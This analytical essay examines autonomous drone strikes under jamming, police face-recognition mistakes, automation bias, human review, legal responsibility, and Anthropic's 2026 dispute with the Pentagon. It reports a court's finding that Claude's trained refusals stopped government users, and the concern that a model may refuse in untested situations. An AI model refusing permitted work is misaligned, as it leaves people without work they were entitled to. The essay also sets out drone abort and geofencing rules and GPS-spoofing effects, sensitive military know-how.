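Ukraine's defence ministry says a person still decides on each strike. Intercepted footage described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* is consistent with this. The screen shows repeated signal losses, then a message that the drone is awaiting confirmation of its target, and only then a lock. The link must be working at the moment of confirmation. The New York Times reports that some weapons in Ukraine can already identify targets at the end of a flight without human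 involvement. That would bring them close to the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The risk that jamming will cut the link to the pilot is a convincing reason to let software finish an attack that a person has just approved on a target still in view. It is a much weaker reason to let software choose a new target, because the pilot's inability to choose doesn't show that the software would choose well.

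### What the safeguards cost

The most cautious rule is for the drone to abort whenever the link fails and try to land somewhere harmless. Under this rule the Borysivka strike would have failed like the two before it, and any enemy with a jammer could protect himself. A less restrictive rule lets the drone finish the strike if it had already locked on to an approved target when the link failed. It must abort if it loses the link before locking on, or loses sight of the target afterwards. Some vehicles that briefly pass under trees would therefore escape.

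Armed forces can also limit how long and where a drone may act alone. An expert quoted by UNN warns that on an unsupervised flight of 200 km, an error could lead a drone to threaten friendly forces or civilians. At 100 km/h, that flight would take two hours. A limit of 20 seconds and a few hundred metres leaves far less time and distance for such errors, but the drone then cannot search for a target that has moved. A geographical limit depends on the drone's estimate of its position. If a false satellite signal shifts that estimate by 2 km, the permitted area shifts with it, unless the drone can check its position by other means.

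Approving a target before launch works however strong the jamming is, because the drone needs no link afterwards. This suits a fixed target such as a fuel depot, but a person may have left by the time of the strike, as in the Gaza case in which the army bombed a house seven hours after the target was thought to be at home. Approval for a type of target, such as any tank in a certain valley, stays valid longer but leaves the drone to identify the individual vehicle.

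Advocates of autonomy tend to overlook another option, which is to protect the link between the drone and its pilot. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and radio jamming does not affect the signal inside it. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers are fitting cables to cheaper drones and using some cabled drones as relays, to extend tactical drones' range to as much as 60 km. Cables add weight and can snag or break, but where a cable is practical, the pilot can still see the drone's video and call off an attack.

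### Resistance to the police

Few people the police pursue can jam a radio link or fake a satellite signal. They are more likely to stay indoors or get rid of a phone or car that officers can trace. The trace may then lead officers to someone else, as it did with the warehouse worker who bought Martin Cole's Honda. An officer who treats every mismatch between a person and a recorded phone or car as a sign of evasion would make this worse, because honest people also sell cars and change phones.

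A street camera scans thousands of people who are not wanted for each one who is, and a drone over a housing estate films everyone's garden. Police therefore have more reason than an army not to let software act alone. They also have less need to, because aborting a pursuit does them much less harm than it does soldiers under attack. If a police drone loses its link and flies home, the suspect usually gets away for the day, and officers can go back to his address or wait for another sighting.

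Better hardware does not change this balance. Skydio redesigned its drone after it failed in Ukraine, and the new version is also meant for commercial and public-safety customers. The redesign may give police a steadier radio link, but nothing about it shows that the drone can tell two men in similar jackets apart.

### Testing against an opponent who learns

The simulated pursuers around Times Square did well until they met an evader trained to beat them, so a useful test would include a second team that tries to make the system fail. That team should know roughly how the system works, see the results of each round and be free to change its tactics before the next. Testers would publish the hit rate or detection rate for every round, so that buyers could see how fast it falls and how long an update takes to restore it.

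Tests should count every drone launched, including those that never reach the target. For each one, testers should record whether the link failed, whether the software locked on, what it locked on to and what it hit. The range should include decoys, civilian vehicles and people who resemble the target, because a test with a single vehicle in an empty field cannot show whether the software would choose the wrong target. For a system said to recognise individuals, testers also need volunteers who look alike and an independent record of where each person was.

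Estimating how often a system kills the wrong people takes a larger sample than estimating how often it hits its target. The seven makers in the Ukrainian trial flew at most 21 attempts between them. Even if there had been decoys on the range and no wrong hits, the true error rate could still be as high as 13 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 attempts without a wrong hit, the upper limit would be about 1 percent, but only for the tactics the opposing team had tried.

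Ukrainian commanders could also measure the benefit in the field by assigning guided and ordinary drones at random to similar missions in the same sector and week, then comparing the results per launch. A second drone often films the strike, as one did at Borysivka, so existing footage may provide much of the evidence. Police could repeat the National Physical Laboratory's watch-list test with volunteers who try to avoid recognition.

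## Does human review stop the mistakes?

Police forces and armies often answer worries about error by pointing out that a person approves each arrest or strike, as some laws and military policies demand. The software may be wrong, they argue, but someone will notice in time. For approval to be a real check, the reviewer needs five things:

- Time to examine the evidence. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each junior target in Gaza, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider early reports of such hurried reviews likely incorrect.
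- Information that did not come from the system, such as fingerprints or proof of where someone was.
- Competence at the task, whether that is comparing faces or judging how precise a phone's location is.
- Authority to refuse.
- No penalty for refusing. A contractor whose bonus depends on speed loses money by stopping to check a doubtful address.

### Testing people who take advice from machines

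Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants received advice described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

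These differences are small, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice, so the study is better evidence of who relies on algorithms than of whether that reliance is excessive.

Kahn's team later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. In the easier rounds, participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the algorithm was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for practice scores and other differences. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and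 9.0 percent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the algorithm was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, but this figure seems to count people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. If it didn't, the cadets would have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, even though they had scored 77 percent in practice. The result on wrong advice is more convincing and suggests that military training may help, though the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and no lives depended on their answers.

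### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Reviewing a face-recognition search is hard because the software has already picked out people who look alike. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Trained passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

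Professional facial examiners make errors about 30 percent of the time on average in simulated searches, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, 149 American adults compared a surveillance picture of a robber with three lookalike candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. The scores explained about a tenth of the variation in ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.10), leaving aside differences between participants.

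Participants chose each of the three candidates about equally often, so the scores did not affect whom they accused. But 110 of the 149 accused someone. The participants, who earned $2.65 for the online survey, did badly on an attention check, and detectives may take more care. Still, the result suggests that a list of candidates can mislead people even if it shows no scores.

The Italian police's system always returns 50 candidates, whether or not the wanted person is in the database. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested 180 untrained people on lists of this length. When the right face was missing, participants made fewer false identifications seeing faces in groups than seeing them one at a time. The team included members of the Italian forensic police, but none of these experiments tested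 working police officers.

### Arrests on a match alone

For *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post examined records from 23 American police departments that kept enough detail to show how officers had followed up matches. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

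This is a share of departments, not of arrests, and a department needed only one such arrest to be counted among the 15. The sample also may not be typical. The reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, but only 40 shared arrest records, and 17 of those 40 gave too little detail to judge.

The case of Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, shows how several people can review a lead without catching a mistake. It unfolded in six steps:

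1. In April and May 2025, someone used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota.
2. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the photograph on a fake card with face-recognition software from the company Clearview AI. It returned a social-media picture of Lipps as a possible match, according to the complaint described in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.
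3. West Fargo shared the lead with Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also included the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later observed that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person using it, MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports.
4. A Fargo detective sought an arrest warrant. No bank witness had identified Lipps, and nothing placed her in North Dakota, according to her complaint, which Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes.
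5. The local prosecutor's office reviewed the case without catching the mistake.
6. Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, on 14 July. She spent more than five months in custody, partly because of unrelated probation violations. The charges were dropped after her lawyer produced bank records indicating that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts.

Fargo's police treated the software's output as enough for an arrest. Their detectives didn't find out where Lipps was on the days of the thefts, which was the check that would have mattered most. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead from the software in a similar case, but charged nobody because they lacked evidence.

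Zibolski told reporters that his department had overlooked steps, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He ordered unit commanders to approve cases before detectives use face recognition, and limited searches to state and federal services. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists five new requirements, but finding independent evidence before seeking a warrant is not among them. A commander could catch the next mistake by asking where the suspect was on the day of the crime, but may miss it by reading only the detective's file. The Fargo Police Department's written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), also calls for a monthly review of searches and case outcomes, which could show how often leads are wrong.

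### Evidence that only looks independent

Asking a witness may not provide the missing evidence. In the St. Louis area, detectives ran a blurred image of a man in a hood and surgical mask, who had helped to beat a security guard, through facial recognition software, which suggested Christopher Gatlin, among others. Eight months after the attack, officers showed photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered little. He first leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap. The guard's choice was the only evidence behind the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

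Even a witness with a good memory might have chosen him. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told The Washington Post that software may find someone so similar to the attacker that many people could not tell the two apart. A witness who picks that person is confirming the same resemblance that put him in the line-up.

A different mistake led to the arrest of Jason Vernau in Miami. The software correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Comparing the faces again would only have confirmed the match. His lawyer said police never checked the time of the transaction, which would have revealed the mistake.

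In Reno, Nevada, an officer dismissed independent evidence that a facial recognition match was wrong. In 2023, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a banned customer, but Killinger was carrying several identity documents in another name. The officer suspected that he was conspiring with someone at the state's motor-vehicle department. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and check the fingerprints afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In January 2026, the officer testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none, according to Killinger's complaint.

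The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. By June 2026 the known total was at least 15, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Neither number gives an error rate, because police seldom disclose that they used facial recognition and nobody knows how many arrests it led to. Some uncorroborated matches are probably right. In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four arrests based on uncorroborated matches, one of which had led to a guilty plea. In November 2026 a federal judge let another man sue a Florence detective over a 2024 arrest, ruling that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

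### How many reviewers?

Proper checking takes staff, and a simple formula gives the minimum:

reviewers needed = alerts per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

In an earlier example, cameras scanned a million people over ten hours and wrongly matched one in 1,000, producing about 1,090 alerts, or 109 an hour. If a proper check takes six minutes, the police need eleven reviewers. Two reviewers could spend only 66 seconds on each alert. If the cameras wrongly match one person in 10,000 instead, there are 19 alerts an hour, and two reviewers are just enough.

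Even a team with just enough reviewers for the average number of alerts will fall behind at times, because alerts do not arrive evenly. A reviewer who takes six minutes per alert on average can handle ten an hour. If eight an hour arrive at random, and some checks take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 24 minutes before a check begins. At nine an hour, the average wait is 54 minutes. By then, someone flagged by a street camera will usually have gone, so the reviewer has a strong reason to hurry.

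Military checks may take much longer. If software proposes 100 targets a day and each needs four hours of work, an army needs 50 analysts on eight-hour shifts. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting software to match the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the software saved time by gathering information, the analysts could still have checked each target as carefully as before, but the comparison does not show whether they did.

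Long sessions and time pressure make people worse at spotting that two photographs show different people, according to research summarised in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. Accurate software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. About 99.4 percent of London's alerts in 2026 were correct, so an officer who approved every alert would rarely be wrong and would get little practice at spotting mistakes.

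### People make mistakes without machines too

Removing the software would not eliminate the errors, because people also misidentify others. The Post cites 986 American exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of the total. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else.

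Overruling a machine can be deadly as well. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn write that crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings of Patriot air-defence missiles, together with errors in the automated identification of aircraft, contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people.

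Some experiments find that people and software work best together. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues averaged one forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm they tested. The result was more accurate than the combined ratings of two examiners. However, the examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces separately, whereas a police reviewer usually sees the software's answer first.

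Giving a person the final decision can also make a good system's results worse. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed participants the decisions of software that was right about every pair of faces in the test. The advice helped them, but none of them matched the software's perfect score. This does not show that police should drop human review, because the software may make mistakes on images that are harder than the test photographs, such as a blurred image from a train platform.

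### When review reduces error

How much a review helps depends mostly on how many false alerts it stops. Suppose a reviewer receives the 90 correct and 100 false alerts from the earlier base-rate example. She confirms 90 percent of the correct ones, mistakenly letting nine wanted people go. If she accepts 14 percent of the false alerts, as the passport officers did, precision rises from 47 to 85 percent. If she accepts half of them because the faces look so alike, it rises only to 62 percent.

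A reviewer will stop more false alerts if she can check something besides the face. Police in London can ask the person flagged for a name and identity documents, and none of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest. When the only evidence is a photograph, the reviewer should record her own judgement before seeing the software's score or the candidate's criminal record. A second reviewer should do the same without knowing what the first decided. Two officers who approve a strike after reading the same dossier can both repeat any error in it.

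Agencies should choose reviewers by testing them. Some passport officers were very accurate, but neither training nor years of service predicted which ones. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the people who did best with the software's help also tended to be good at matching faces without it.

An agency could test whether reviewers stop mistakes by planting known false matches among the real alerts and counting how many they reject. It would need a safeguard so that nobody acts on a planted match. If reviewers reject 90 percent in a quiet hour but 40 percent in a busy one, the agency needs more staff or fewer alerts. It should also plant false matches when a commander is pressing for results, because rejecting a match is hardest then.

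## Who is answerable when a pursuit goes wrong?

Before anyone gives final approval for an arrest or a strike, other people have chosen the suspect, gathered the data and decided how much evidence is enough, though the final approver is the easiest to blame. Two mistakes from earlier sections show how this work is divided. One is the bombing of a house in Gaza at 3 a.m., seven hours after an intelligence team understood that its target was there. The other is the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota.

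| Role | The strike in Gaza | The arrest of Lipps |
|---|---|---|
| Put the person on the list | Intelligence officers, with or without Lavender's help | A West Fargo investigator ran the search, and Fargo's detectives adopted the result |
| Set the threshold | Commanders, who could have required a fresh fix before each strike | Fargo's police managers, who could have required evidence besides a match |
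| Supplied the data | Surveillance staff, who could see how old the fix was | West Fargo's police, who knew that the photograph came from a fake identity card |
| Built the model | Developers, who could have made old alerts expire | Clearview AI, which could not know where Lipps had been |
| Approved the action | Officers, who could have asked for another check on the house | Prosecutors and a judge, who could have asked what placed her in North Dakota |
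| Carried it out | An aircrew, who probably knew little beyond the coordinates | Officers in Tennessee, who had a warrant |

In Gaza, the people who could see how old the location data was were probably not the ones who released the bomb. In Fargo, several people could have stopped the arrest and had an obvious question to ask. Tracing the steps explains both mistakes, which bears on the claim that machines leave nobody to blame.

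### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap if no person can fairly take the blame for it because a machine's behaviour intervened. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can foresee what they will do.
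3. When such a machine causes harm, nobody may meet the first condition, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who would answer for their deaths.

1. An army may fight justly only if somebody can answer for the people it kills.
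2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army that the machine might choose badly. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander cannot, because the more the machine chooses for itself, the less his orders determine whom it attacks.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

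Both arguments are weak because they require a person to foresee the particular mistake, rather than how often mistakes will happen. At the 10 percent error rate that Israeli staff found in their sample, Lavender's list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 wrong names. Nobody could know in advance which names were wrong, but a commander who had seen the error rate knew roughly how many to expect. A quarry owner who knows that one blast in ten throws rock onto the road is answerable for the injuries, even though he cannot predict whose car the rock will hit.

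Matthias's second step also applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not change on its own after the military installs it. A buyer can therefore test the same model it will use. Testing will not reveal every surprising answer, but it weakens the excuse that nobody could have known.

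This supports the first common reply to Sparrow, that commanders answer for deploying a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Marcus Schulzke made a version of this reply in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), dividing responsibility among those who set the conditions under which the machine acts. Sparrow would say that this makes the commander responsible only for taking a risk, which is a lesser charge than killing prisoners. He is right that the charge is lesser, and perhaps lighter than the victims' families would want, but somebody still answers for the deaths.

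A second answer is the state, which is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whichever soldier was at fault. Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. Collecting the money is difficult. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi forces sue Germany in Italian courts. A family in Gaza or Tehran would face the same obstacle if it sued abroad.

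According to the third reply, the gap comes from a lack of proof or of will to hold people responsible, and has little to do with the machine. In August 2021 American drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, then killed its driver, the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family. No public account suggests that an AI system chose the car. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes and confirmation bias but no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody, even though people had made every decision and investigators could interview them.

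### When a person formally decides

Almost all the systems in use only support human decisions, so Sparrow's third step does not apply to them as it stands. An officer could have rejected Lavender's suggestion. But an officer with 20 seconds and no other evidence lacks the knowledge to judge when to refuse, and automation bias makes refusal even less likely. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in an article of that name (2019), because the person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

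Someone is still responsible. Someone decided that 20 seconds was enough, and people alone made that decision, with more time and better information than the person who clicked. When a system supports a human decision, it is usually fairest to look first at those a level or two above that person.

### What a commander must have known

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine for holding superiors answerable. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, sets two main conditions for holding a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control. The first is that he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. The second is that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to report them for investigation.

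The doctrine therefore needs a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit one, and an officer who trusted it may not have committed one either, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them. If the officers in Gaza honestly believed that a militant was asleep in the house, a prosecutor may have no subordinate's crime over which to charge their commander. She could instead charge him over his own orders, such as an order to launch an attack that he knew would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A written rule allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target would help her case by showing what he expected. The army denies that it worked this way.

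The other obstacle is proving what a commander knew. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that a commander must have had information that put him on notice, and that failing to look for it was not enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter with commanders. Under either standard, reports of past mistakes are the best evidence against a commander who carried on regardless. An army that stops checking whom it killed, as Abraham's sources say the Israeli army did for junior targets, saves time but also produces fewer such reports, which protects its commanders whatever the reason for stopping.

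The number of people involved makes individual fault harder to prove. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. If one of four analysts carelessly attached the wrong house to a name, and the log does not show which, each analyst has a 75 percent chance of being innocent, so a court can convict none of them. Logging who entered what would solve that problem, but not the harder one where all four were slightly careless. Criminal law judges each person separately and does not combine four small lapses into one reckless act.

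### Who pays for a wrongful arrest?

In the United States, a person wrongly arrested by local police can sue the officers for violating the Constitution. The officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. The Supreme Court held in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) that an officer who obtained a warrant loses this protection if no reasonably competent officer would have thought the evidence justified it. Judges are immune for their rulings, and prosecutors for most of what they do in court. In a case like Lipps's, this leaves the detective who sought the warrant more exposed to a lawsuit than the people who reviewed his work or the officers who relied on it.

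San Francisco police held Denise Green at gunpoint after a plate reader misread her license plate. Her case shows how officers can act on an alert without any of them taking responsibility for checking it. Those in the car with the reader could not make out her plate in the dark, and radioed the alert to others. The sergeant who stopped her assumed that they had checked it. In 2014 an appeals court refused him immunity and let a jury decide whether he should have checked the plate himself. The city later settled for $495,000.

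A city has no qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. A city with good rules can therefore avoid liability even when officers ignore them, unless the victim proves that officers commonly did so. The Washington Post found that departments broke their own rules on face recognition, and that finding could help a victim who showed the same pattern in one department.

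Federal officers are harder to sue personally, because since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court has left almost no room for new constitutional claims against them. Victims usually sue the government instead, for negligence or another tort. In 2025 the Court removed one of the government's defences in the case of the Atlanta family whose house the FBI raided by mistake, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether another defence applied.

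Liability is also harder to assign when contractors are involved. Suppose a skip-tracing firm whose bonus depends partly on speed sends ICE a wrong address, and officers break down a stranger's door. The statute that lets people sue the government does not cover contractors' negligence. The stranger can sue the firm under state law, but the firm may claim a share of the government's immunity if it did what ICE lawfully told it to. Loose instructions help the firm make that claim, because if ICE defines "verify" to include an inconclusive visit, a careless contractor can argue that it followed orders.

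Software suppliers, who are a step removed from the pursuit itself, commonly tell police to treat a match only as a lead, which puts the duty to check on the buyer. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives military suppliers a stronger defence. A manufacturer can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

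### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 also concerned a developer's warnings and conditions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

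In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore largely about who had the power to rule these uses out.

The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro worsened the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, implying that it might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon. It also denied discussing them with partners such as Palantir, except in routine technical conversations. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that, in a comment to a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC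 Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed press reports identifying the operation as the Maduro raid.

The official record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. No one disputes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before it acted against the company that he had no objection to the use. The accounts differ mainly over what the question implied. An officer planning the next raid could reasonably worry about the question even if the executive meant nothing by it.

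On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was narrower and concerned work for the Pentagon. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

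### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether Anthropic's conduct fits | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
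| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that these refusals had stopped government users more than once, and that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would perform when needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motive did not matter under the statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court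 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On retaliation, the majority relied on timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describes how Anthropic had argued for limits for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Rita Lin in California drew the opposite conclusion from the Pentagon's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown. Both facts are in the record, and the Pentagon could have acted for both reasons.

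The technical evidence favours Anthropic more than the ruling in Washington suggests. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or switch off an installed model, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits, which were promises in a contract. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after installation. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. One of the refusals the majority had in mind seems to have occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later fixed the problem. Trained refusals are still a fair concern for a military buyer, since a model may refuse in a situation that nobody tested.

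Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority's reading would apply to almost every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

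### The case for each side

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander who must answer for a raid has to control the tools he uses in it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, soldiers' lives could depend on an executive who answers to no voter, legislature or military court. A system built from several companies' models might also be subject to several sets of limits. If the law permits too much, Congress can change it, and the change would apply to every supplier.

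Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a buyer who ignores such advice from a developer is risking other people's lives. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives the example of an agency that holds everyone's messages. Reading them all used to cost too much, but a model could now search them and score each citizen's presumed loyalty, which the essay considers a lawful use at present. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers but had acted unlawfully by punishing Anthropic.

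The Pentagon has a stronger case against having to ask permission during an operation than against limits agreed beforehand, since it can plan around those limits or refuse to sign. Anthropic is more persuasive on weapons than on surveillance, because its tests give it knowledge about weapons use that the buyer lacks, while its objection to surveillance is largely a view of what the law ought to forbid.

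Other developers accepted looser terms, at least at first. Axios reported that by February OpenAI, Google and xAI had let military users work without many of the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, though only Claude was then available on classified systems. In July OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

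That list is longer than Anthropic's, so it is odd that the Pentagon accepted it and rejected Anthropic's. Perhaps OpenAI's contracts define the terms so that every lawful use is still allowed, or perhaps the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's conduct as much as to its limits. OpenAI's statement does not settle this, because it does not specify who decides whether a use breaks the rules. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum, but he runs a competitor and may be biased.

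### Does a supplier's limit make anyone more accountable?

Even if the agencies involved in the Gaza and Fargo mistakes had been using Claude, neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have prevented them. A person approved the Gaza strike, so it was not autonomous warfare in the usual sense, and the Fargo search was for one suspect, so it was not mass surveillance. The limits also did not stop the use of Claude in the Maduro raid. A supplier that cannot see the prompts is unlikely to notice a violation, and the victim of a violation generally could not enforce the supplier's contract with the agency, because the victim is not a party to it.

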